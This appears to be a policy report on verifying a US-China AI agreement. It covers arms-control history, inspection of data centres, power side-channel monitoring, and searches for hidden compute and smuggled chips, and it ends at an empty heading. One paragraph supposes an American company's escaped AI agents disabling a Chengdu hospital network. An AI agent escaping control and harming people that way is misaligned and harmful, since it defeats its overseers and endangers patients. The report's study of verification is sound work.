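Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and this time the two sides gave quite different accounts. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said the countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails"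 for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account mentions neither the guardrails nor the agreement on military decisions.

China may well accept both. But only one side has described the understanding, in television interviews, so the other side has nothing to quote if it suspects a breach. No public report shows that the November dialogue took place. Officials may have met quietly, or may have treated the summit as a substitute. Nobody has published a definition of a serious incident, a reporting deadline or the name of an office that would answer the call.

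### What stands in the way

The American wish to stay ahead in AI is the hardest obstacle, because it makes an agreement less attractive to the United States even if China would comply. Bessent's argument that the American lead is what makes China willing to negotiate is partly right, since a country that is behind has more to gain from limits on the country ahead. But a lead only helps in a negotiation if the country ahead is willing to give some of it up. If the United States must always stay ahead to keep China talking, the talks cannot end in an agreement.

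American chip controls complicate an agreement. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips among the big disputes that remained. The controls preserve the American lead for now, and the United States could later offer to relax them in return for inspections. But they may also make an agreement harder to check. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy while it built up its own supply. American companies know how many chips they have sold to China, but outsiders would find it harder to count the chips China makes itself.

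The United States and China seem able to punish each other and negotiate at the same time. In June, after the Pentagon labelled Chinese technology companies as military, China put ten American organisations on an export control list and barred 46 American companies from government purchases. Three months later, the two countries held their first AI dialogue.

Accusations of cyberattack threaten the incident channel more directly. Bessent said in November that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and that an American lead was the best defence. If an American company's escaped agents disabled a hospital network in Chengdu, an immediate call from Washington could keep Chinese officials from treating it as an attack. But the caller would be admitting responsibility to a government that may not believe it was an accident, and might reveal what the agents can do. The more each side suspects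 the other of hacking, the less likely anyone is to make that call. This is also a good reason to set up the channel before an emergency, with agreed deadlines and some protection for honest reports.

Both countries have reasons to distrust inspectors. A frontier data centre holds model weights worth billions of dollars and may also be used for military work. China would worry that American inspectors were choosing targets, while American companies would worry that Chinese inspectors were stealing weights. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect commercial and defence secrets. An agreement will probably need checks that show how much training a site is doing without revealing the model.

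### What the Cold War suggests

The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other at least as much as the United States and China do now, and they still reached agreements. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, they agreed to set up a hotline. That August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They had failed to agree on a complete ban partly because the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviets offered three. So they banned only the tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory.

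In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences and froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Each country checked compliance by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The Soviet Union was allowed about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054, but the Americans had more bombers and more warheads. The two countries added on-site inspection in 1987, when they agreed to destroy an entire class of missiles. They eliminated 2,692 missiles, and inspectors were stationed outside a missile plant in each country.

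The United States has detected at least one arms treaty violation that the other side denied for years. In 1983, American intelligence found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The Soviet government insisted that it was for tracking satellites until 1989, when it admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar.

This history supports starting with what each side can already verify, accepting unequal numbers, and expanding inspections as trust grows. It also shows that rivals can reach an agreement without first settling their other disputes. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the 1972 limits while American forces were fighting in Vietnam against an army the Soviet Union supplied.

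A pessimist can point instead to the failed talks of 1946. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, but would give up its own bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and in 1949 it tested one of its own. The situation in 2026 looks more like 1946 than 1972, since the leader wants to keep its lead and the challenger expects to catch up. By the time the two countries agreed to the 1972 limits, the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

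The 1972 agreement also shows how compute thresholds could fail. It capped missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had just learned to put several warheads on one missile and did not want to give up the advantage. Within a few years the Soviet Union had done the same with larger missiles, and both arsenals grew even though both countries were complying with the agreement. A cap on chips would fail in much the same way if developers kept getting more from each chip.

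AI is harder to limit than missiles partly because data centres, unlike missile silos, earn money and support medical care, so each government would be giving up more. The Soviet-American agreements also took a long time. The first limits on launchers came nine years after the hotline, and another fifteen years passed before the two countries let inspectors in. During those years, the Soviet Union expanded a secret biological weapons programme that nobody could inspect.

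The Cold War suggests that the United States and China are unlikely to agree to a full halt in the next few years, but they may still reach a narrower agreement. The incident channel is the obvious place to begin, because neither country would lose any of its position in the race. The Soviet-American hotline had trained operators on duty day and night, who sent test messages every hour to find faults before a crisis. The AI channel could have the same within weeks if both governments wanted it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Florida. If the channel still has no staff and no reporting deadline a few months after that, there will be very little basis for more ambitious limits.

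## Checking what declared data centres are used for

Checks that measure training without exposing the model would naturally start at declared data centres, which states have reported under an agreement and opened to inspectors. Inspectors have to confirm that the chips did the work the operator reported and no other work.

Suppose that North and South agree to report any training run above 10^25 operations in advance and to let outsiders test the model. North declares a data centre with 20,000 chips, each of which achieves about 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice. Together, these chips could finish a run of that size in about two weeks. Inspectors who visit every few months could miss it, so South needs a record of what the chips did between visits and a good reason to believe that record.

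### One inspection from start to finish

South's inspectors first compare the building with its plans, look for hidden rooms and unexplained cables, and list every chip. They then install cameras and seal the servers so they can tell whether anyone has opened them. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately, because counting chips and setting up cameras requires no new technology. The seals also don't expose any information about North's models.

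Repairs complicate inspection, because an inspector should be watching whenever a technician opens a sealed server. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses figures from Meta to estimate that a chip fails unexpectedly about once in 50,000 hours. At that rate, North's site would have about ten failures a day. Either inspectors stay at the site permanently, or North leaves broken chips in place and replaces them in batches.

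North's operator then declares what the chips are being used for. For example, it might declare that 12,000 are answering customers' questions, 6,000 are simulating the weather, and 2,000 are training a model small enough to need no approval. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, says a full declaration would include the training code, the data and the model's weights. The operator doesn't hand over these secrets.

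Instead, the operator commits to the files by putting each one through a mathematical function that produces a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. North keeps the file and gives South the hash. If South later demands to check the file, North can't substitute an altered version, because the hash wouldn't match.

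A hash shows that a file hasn't changed, but the file could have been false from the start. The log is therefore more convincing if it comes from equipment that North can't manipulate, such as a network tap, which copies the data passing through a cable. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world, hash all the traffic, and send the inspectors only the hashes.

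Neither country has to trust the other's electronics in this design. Simple glass splitters divide the light in the optical fibres, so each side gets its own copy of the signals and can check what the other side's equipment did. When the gateway needs random numbers, both sides contribute to them and neither can choose the result. The gateway also evens out the timing of messages and overwrites spare fields in them, since either could carry a hidden signal. The design doesn't prevent secret training inside the building, but it makes the resulting model hard to get out.

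Once South has the hashes, it picks some of the recorded work at random. North mustn't know the choice in advance, or it could prepare honest records for those pieces alone. Equipment that both sides trust then repeats the selected work. To check training, it loads a saved copy of the half-trained model, trains it on the recorded data, and compares the result with the next saved copy. To check an answer given to a customer, it gives the same model the same question and compares the answers. It checks a weather simulation in the same way as training, using saved states of the simulated atmosphere.

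Even if the operator is honest, repeating a computation may not give exactly the same result, because computers round numbers and the order in which chips add them can change the last digits. The operator can avoid most of these differences by recording the order, the random choices and the way it grouped the requests. Baker and colleagues think exact repetition is feasible for inference, the running of a finished model. According to Cankaya and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek published software for this in April 2026, supposedly with little loss of speed.

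Inspectors need this precision because an operator could hide data in any variation they tolerate. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, an operator with 200,000 chips at a site could smuggle a one-terabyte model out in the site's answers in under three days. This is the biggest known gap in their design.

A forger might also produce a training record that passes the spot checks without having done the training it describes. Baker and colleagues suggest choosing the model's starting weights and the order of its data at random, which makes it much harder to work backwards from a desired result to a false record. Inspectors can also check that each saved copy of the model performs especially well on the data it was most recently trained on, as a genuine copy would. Researchers have done only limited testing of these defences, and a new kind of forgery might get past them.

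### How many samples are enough

Suppose that the log divides the work into pieces that each took the same amount of computation, and that 1% of the pieces break the rule. A single random sample misses the breach 99% of the time. With 300 independent samples, the chance of finding at least one breach is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The total amount of work doesn't affect this result, so 300 samples work as well for a huge data centre as for a small one. Rarer breaches take more samples to catch. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if only 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 samples give a 96% chance of catching at least one.

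A forbidden training run would take up enough of a data centre's work that inspectors would be likely to find it by checking samples. North's 20,000 chips can perform about 6.2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, so a run of 10^25 operations would make up 16% of the work in that period. If North had recorded the run as customer service, inspectors would need to check only 18 samples for a 95% chance of finding it. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets a lower limit of 10^24 operations. A run just over that limit would make up about 1.6% of the work, and inspectors would have a 99% chance of finding it with 300 samples.

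These figures assume that every sample from the forbidden work reveals the breach. If the re-run exposes a false record only half the time, the chance of catching a 1% breach with 300 samples falls from 95% to 78%. South could make up for this by doubling the number of samples, but extra samples would not help if North had found a forgery that always passes.

The calculation also assumes that the log is complete. A government that wanted to cheat would probably leave the forbidden run out of the log, where sampling could never find it. Inspectors need other methods to detect unrecorded work.

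### Checking a model without seeing it

Repeating even a short piece of training requires the model's complete weights, which North won't hand to a rival. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes two ways around this problem. Both use a neutral data centre that the two countries build, guard and inspect together, but they differ in how North's own data centre produces the hashes.

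The first approach relies on confidential computing, a security feature that some leading AI chips already have. The chip keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner, runs only a program that both sides have approved, and signs the result so others can tell where it came from. In North's data centre, these chips would produce signed hashes of the code and data they used. Britain's AI Security Institute has already tried using confidential computing to run safety tests without exposing the model or the tests, in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools.

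In the second approach, networking equipment hashes the data passing between groups of chips or in and out of the building. The chips themselves don't need to be trustworthy, so this approach could work with older chips. Harack and colleagues consider the basic technology mature, but they don't know how hard or expensive it would be to install at scale. They suggest combining both approaches, because someone who broke the chips' security would still have to evade the network equipment.

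The check is similar in both cases. Suppose South wants to confirm that North's 2,000 training chips were used to train the small model. North sends the selected records, encrypted, to the neutral data centre. A computer there checks that they match the hashes South already holds, repeats the work and runs South's tests. It gives both countries the result and deletes North's data. South learns whether the model passed, but never sees its weights or the customers' questions.

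South may want to keep its test questions secret so that North can't train a model to pass them. North may worry that a secret test will extract something valuable. They can partly solve this by letting North read the program that runs the tests, but not the questions, and by limiting the program's output to a single yes or no so that it can't leak much.

The neutral data centre would be a very attractive target for spies, since it would sometimes hold both countries' best models. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that no civilian AI data centre is believed to be able to withstand a serious attack by a government with strong hackers, and that reaching that level of security would take years. Until then, a cautious government might allow checks on its older models but refuse them on its newest, which are the most important to check.

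Harack and colleagues suggest building small military data centres inside shipping containers, to keep inspections from helping a rival choose military targets. Both sides would inspect and seal a container, and its owner could then move it to a secret location while its sensors kept reporting that nobody had opened it. They call the idea highly speculative, partly because the sensor readings might reveal where the container is.

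### Finding work that nobody recorded

Inspectors can look for unrecorded work by checking whether the declared work accounts for the time the chips were running. North's site has about 43 million chip-hours available in 90 days, and a run of 10^25 operations would use about 7 million of them. If the declared work needed 42 million, only about 1 million would be left, which is too few for the run.

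Inspectors would have difficulty estimating how many chip-hours the declared work needed. Baker and colleagues note that AI chips can run at anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of their peak speed, depending on the job and how well engineers have tuned it. A 20% error in the inspectors' estimate would be almost 9 million chip-hours, more than the run they are looking for. An operator could exploit this by declaring that its work ran more slowly than it did.

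Power use gives the inspectors separate evidence. Chips report their own power use, but the operator controls the reporting software and could falsify the readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) therefore clamped a probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 other kinds of computing. Their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

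A program can use a chip's power use to tell training from inference because only training updates the model's weights. During an update, the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory, so its power use briefly drops. Gargiulo and Kulp tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. A program prepared for other disguises still caught at least 99% of the training in three cases. It did clearly worse on the fourth until they added a rule to detect the drop in power. The disguises slowed training by between 28% and 69%, so anyone who evaded detection would still need more time or more chips.

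In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the permitted work and had a program flag anything different, instead of teaching it what training looks like. Inspectors then don't have to guess how someone might disguise training. In a test on one chip, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

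That is a very good result for one chip, but if each of North's 20,000 chips produced false alarms at the same rate, the inspectors would get about 2,300 an hour. They could ignore isolated alarms, because finishing a run of 10^25 operations within 90 days takes at least 3,200 chips, and alarms from that many chips at once would be hard to explain innocently. But neither experiment tested many chips working together, and Kimpson used a tiny model with 168 million weights.

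Kimpson's monitor also depends on the original recording. If inspectors forget to record one kind of permitted work, the alarm sounds almost constantly whenever the chip does that work, so they soon notice the mistake. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may treat training as normal and fail to sound the alarm, which is more dangerous. Inspectors should therefore control the chips during the recording. They should also run known training occasionally to check that the alarm sounds, although Kimpson found that this test doesn't expose every kind of tampering.

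Another option is to make large training runs impractical by limiting the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. Answering questions needs little outside traffic, because text takes up little data. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, the group sends out about one megabyte of plain text per second. Training a model with a trillion weights across many groups would require the chips to keep exchanging updates to all those weights. A single exchange could be two terabytes, which would take more than three weeks to send at one megabyte per second.

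One group working alone would need about six years to reach 10^25 operations. The limit also requires only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors don't have to see any code, so it is one of the more attractive options for an early agreement. However, better methods of training over slow connections would weaken the limit. It also wouldn't stop someone from using 128 chips to retrain an existing model for a new purpose, which takes far less computation than building one.

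### Six layers of checks

Because each tool can fail, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers. Three are technical and three rely on people.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | What can make up for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign a record of the programs and data they used | Attackers find flaws, and some can't be repaired after manufacture | Taps and sensors collect evidence from outside the chip |
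| Network taps | Separate devices copy a sample of the data moving between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware, and simpler ones miss some traffic | Power sensors respond to work that sends little over the network |
| Power and other physical sensors | Inspectors compare measurements with the declared work and repeat samples of it | The margin of error leaves room for some hidden work | Chip records and taps give more exact detail |
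| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report breaches in private | A few loyal people may keep a secret | Technical checks don't depend on anyone speaking up |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | People can lie | Logs give inspectors facts to compare with the answers |
| National intelligence | States gather information for themselves | Other countries may not believe the findings | Inspectors can follow up a tip on site |

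Baker and colleagues intend each layer, once fully developed, to be able to verify compliance on its own. One layer can also expose tampering with another. A government that wanted to plant a flaw in its chips would need engineers to design it and perhaps technicians to install it, and any of them might reveal it. Even if none of them did, the power readings might not match the chips' records.

However, the three technical layers of the six could all fail together if inspectors missed a room, because they all depend on inspectors having found every chip and cable in the building. A government that wants to cheat will also look for the weakest point in the whole system, so excellent checks at declared sites would give it more reason to build an undeclared one.

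The chips' own security features are the most informative layer and probably the hardest to trust. Baker and colleagues report that security researchers working alone or on small budgets have repeatedly broken leading chip companies' protections. A rival government, which could spend much more and might control the chip factory, would be far more dangerous. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices are a better first choice because engineers can add them to existing chips and design them solely for security.

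### What the checks cannot tell

Measurements from outside can show whether chips are running, roughly how much work they are doing, and probably whether they are training a model or using one. Inspectors need the hashes and the re-run to find out which model ran or what data it learned from.

None of this shows why someone wanted an answer. If a gene-therapy laboratory and a weapons programme sent the same request, the power use, the hash and the answer would be identical. Harack and colleagues add that a model can't distinguish a professional testing computer defences from a criminal attacking them. To tell such users apart, an inspector would need evidence from outside the data centre, such as a contract or what happened in the laboratory afterwards.

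Random sampling is also a poor way to find dangerous requests, because even a few could be enough to do harm. If ten requests out of a billion came from a weapons programme, a random sample of 300 would have about a three-in-a-million chance of including one. Software in the neutral data centre could instead screen every request without showing inspectors the ordinary ones, but it would also flag the gene-therapy laboratory.

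AI agents that use the internet are also hard to check, because a re-run needs the same inputs and web pages change. Harack and colleagues warn that outside tools also give an operator ways to move data in and out, and that this may create unsolvable problems. Operators could record everything an agent received, but inspectors would still struggle to know what the agent's messages meant to someone outside. A data centre that mostly runs agents would therefore be much harder to check than one that mostly trains models.

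These checks are far better at verifying limits on training than bans on particular uses. Persecuting a minority may need only a modest number of chips doing what looks like normal office work, and a drone's chip is on board, outside any data centre. Harack and colleagues expect that even after five years of serious effort, rules on AI weapons would be verifiable only to a limited extent.

### How soon this could work

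In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify rules on what data centres compute. They thought verification could become possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Devices outside the chips might take as little as several months to design, build and install, but new security features inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's supply. Scher and Thiergart were less optimistic about most of the technology, which they said needed years of research. But they thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor in under two years and then attach it to existing chips.

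Estimates like these assume that the work is funded. Baker and colleagues found that most of the technical problems they listed were getting little or no attention in early 2025. They mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025, which is very little for equipment that has to withstand the intelligence services of a major power.

The work from 2026 is encouraging but small in scale. The two power experiments each used a single chip, and engineers have not yet tested the gateway in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues think a demonstration would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and that the parts would cost less than the labour. At that price, governments have little reason to wait for a treaty before building one. Installing the equipment everywhere would be a much bigger job. Precise power checks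 might need a sensor on every chip, millions in all, although one per rack of servers would be enough if governments accepted larger errors.

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. An inspector who can walk through the building at any time, see which cables connect which chips and watch technicians at work can notice that 3,200 chips have been wired together, even without a perfect gateway. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for AI agreements and finds that seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include repeating declared work.

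This argument is convincing for the number of chips and the layout of cables, which inspectors can see. It is weaker for what the chips are doing, because a chip looks the same whether it is training a model or answering a customer. Without the technology to check this confidentially, the operator would have to show inspectors its code and logs, which confidential checks are supposed to avoid. Governments that want an agreement soon will therefore have to accept more intrusion than governments that can wait for better devices.

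If inspectors still can't tell what some chips are doing, the operator can switch them off. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires this whenever the available checks don't give enough assurance, and inspectors would keep confirming that the chips stay off. Verifying that a chip has no power is much easier than verifying what it is computing. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown the reliable last resort, since an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point.

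They assess only whether this would work technically. Switching off North's site would idle $600 million worth of chips, at $30,000 each, and cut off its customers, so North would suspect South of raising doubts to hurt its economy. The agreement would need to define in advance what counts as enough assurance and who decides. North could also refuse, but inspectors on site would know within hours, while a forbidden run using every chip in the building would still need about two weeks.

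## Finding data centres and chips that were not declared

Inspectors could know everything about North's declared data centre and still not know whether North has a second one that it never reported. South would have to look for a second one from outside, without knowing where it might be.

The difficulty of the search depends mainly on how big the hidden project has to be. Suppose North wants to train a model with 10^26 operations in six months, or about 15.8 million seconds. A chip like the NVIDIA H100, running at 40% of its peak, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so North needs

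10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 1.58 × 10^7) ≈ 16,000 chips

Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so the site's 16,000 chips need roughly 22 megawatts. A run of 10^25 operations needs a tenth as many chips, or 1,600, which draw 2.2 megawatts.

A 22-megawatt data centre is fairly unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. South's analysts could look closely at a thousand large sites, but they would struggle if they had to include smaller ones, which could bring the total to 30,000.

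North's project would also shrink as training became more efficient. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year. At that rate, an equally capable model would need far less equipment within a few years.

| When North starts | Chips for a six-month run | Power | What the site resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 16,000 | 22 MW | A large data centre |
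| In one year | 2,700 | 3.7 MW | A small data centre |
| In two years | 440 | 0.6 MW | A hospital or large supermarket |
| In three years | 75 | 0.1 MW | A shipping container |

At the slower rate of threefold a year, North would reach the last row in about five years instead of three. It could also make the project smaller today by taking longer, since a fourteen-month run would need less than 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites will be the first part of an AI agreement to fail as the necessary computation falls. Checks at known sites and controls on new chips should last longer.

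### Satellite images and heat

Koopmanschap and Barten report a test in which a program that sorted satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The 10-megawatt mark matters because of cooling. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts, and they usually stand next to very large buildings. A data centre with 10,000 chips can fit into 2,000 square metres, so a row of towers looks odd beside such a small building. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel. The satellite result comes from a single test with public images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

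Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than finding one in a whole country. The Federation of American Scientists report *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns that ordinary satellite images are poorly suited to finding unknown sites, because the buildings can look too generic. The images work best for checking what somebody has already announced. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna said the steel structures of its new data centre in Ajman were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at a data centre owned by the AI company xAI, though the company had permits for 15.

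A study of a Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much outsiders can learn about a known data centre. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units on the roofs, worked out how much heat they could remove, and inferred how much power the servers could use. They excluded one of the three zones because it had too few cooling towers for AI chips. In the other two, they found four finished buildings with room for 286 megawatts of servers. They could tell which buildings were running partly from water vapour over a cooling tower and the coloured smears that spinning fans leave in satellite images. Three were running, with a total of 170 megawatts according to *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry on the site by the research group Epoch AI.

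The images don't show the chips, so Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed a four-month delay between sale and use. They concluded that the site was running about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which together equal about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. This estimate is precise enough to show that Horinger has only about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. But the ends of the range differ by 105,000 H100s, enough for six projects the size of North's. The range is this wide even though Huawei wasn't hiding anything. Construction began after an official ceremony, and company documents described the servers.

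A data centre's heat is harder to hide than its chips. FAS expects that the thermal satellite HotSat-2, launched in March 2026 with a resolution of 3.5 metres, would probably show the heat from a data centre's roofs and chillers. But other buildings, such as bakeries, also give off heat, and North could put its chips where satellites cannot detect the heat.

An undeclared data centre could be hidden on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers an undersea site equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips. In most open coastal water, the heat would disperse before a satellite could detect it. An underwater microphone would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to detect the site, which usually means inside the other country's territorial waters. Building the site would be much more conspicuous, because perhaps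 only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables it needs.

Repairs would be an even bigger problem. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, almost exactly the size of North's project, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. To fix many such faults, someone has to unplug a part or clean a fibre. Teague and colleagues think a cheating government would more likely choose a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where technicians can come and go without a ship.

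### Electricity records

A disguised building still needs electricity. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, examined how the United States could use its grid to find groups of just 16 H100s, about the largest that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. With cooling, such a group draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes, whereas most businesses use much less at night. In a sample of 796 buildings that average more than 50 kilowatts, only six had such a steady load.

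Electricity companies have already found sites this small. In the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that they had about 4,000 sites at the peak, each using roughly as much power as 16 chips. The utility compared the electricity entering each part of its network with the total on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

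A more careful violator would hide the chips behind the meter of a factory that already uses at least five times as much power as they do. Parshall estimates that 235,000 American sites could hide a 16-chip group this way. A violator who spread a run of 10^26 operations over two years would need about 130 such groups, and fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year over that period would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 a year.

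A run of 10^25 operations would need only 13 sites, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year to have the same chance. Efficiency gains therefore make this method less effective as well. Parshall's figures also assume that inspectors always find the chips when they visit the right building.

These results are encouraging for a government looking for private violators at home, but much less useful against a cheating government, which controls the meters and can build its own generators, which Parshall's study leaves out. South could look for new power lines by satellite. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries share electricity data, which is usually less sensitive than other intelligence, but North would supply its own data. Searching electricity records also affects innocent people. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who used a lot of power, and the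 Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, sued.

### Counting chips

Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for data centres, partly because several small sites can work together on one training run. Very few factories can make the chips, and only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply the fast memory the chips need. Inspectors could add up the chips the factories have made, subtract those in declared data centres and those that have worn out, and get an upper limit on how many could be hidden.

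That limit is currently high. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think many of the others are traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for about 60 projects like North's. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the chips to the buildings that house them.

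Smugglers falsify their paperwork, which makes the records less reliable. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because no one knows much about the trade. Even the lowest figure is more than half of what North needs.

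Chips could help by reporting where they are. A trusted server in Singapore would send a chip a random number, and the chip would sign it with a secret key and send it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so an answer after four milliseconds proves the chip is no more than 400 kilometres away. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds. But a smuggler who extracted the key could have another computer in Singapore answer for the chip, and MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work warns that current chips can't stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this.

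The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips. These could be inspections, company statements or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that the company could track its chips.

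*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the government up to a year to impose the checks, and it would accept "periodic" audits. These audits need not be a surprise, so an operator who knew the date could move the chips out beforehand.

In November the bill was one of three on chip security that Congress might add to its annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three bills on chip exports. The main one would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress had not yet passed the combined bill.

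The Chip Security Act covers exports, so American officials could use it to learn about chips in Malaysia. An international agreement would also need to give Chinese officials information about chips in Texas, which the Act would not do.

Instead of smuggling chips, a company can also rent them in another country. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule is meant to slow Chinese AI, but it could also help verification, because data-centre operators now have a strong reason to find out who their customers are. Satellites can't identify these customers. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as admitting that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it.

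ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses computing power unless it makes operators identify their customers, as banks must. The government could apply such a rule to many operators. Weijers, Veld and Baker examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them, measured by investment. A customer could still use a front company or rent from an operator with no American chips.

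### Whether export controls help

Scher and Thiergart argue that export controls make verification easier by concentrating computing power in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part. The controls seem to be holding China back. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, says that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

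The opposing argument is that the controls push China to make chips that no foreign registry covers. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicted that Chinese developers would still prefer Western chips when they could get them, so looser controls would probably keep more of China's computing on chips that Americans can count. Chinese production is also growing. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in fast memory will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. A Huawei executive has claimed that Chinese chip firms have largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, but Epoch AI's figures don't support this.

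Huawei's lag behind Nvidia would make a secret project hardly any harder to hide, though it matters a great deal in a race. By Cottier and Bye's figures, a project that needed 16,000 H100s could use about 21,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips instead. That is just over 2% of the estimated 907,000 that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026.

Ending the controls wouldn't solve this problem, because China adopted a policy of making its own chips years before the main controls began in 2022. A registry that covered Huawei would need inspectors in Chinese chip factories, and China has little reason to admit them while the United States is trying to deny those factories better equipment. So the controls help to keep the number of countries small, but they make it harder to count the chips in China, the country that matters most.

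### Money, employees and spies

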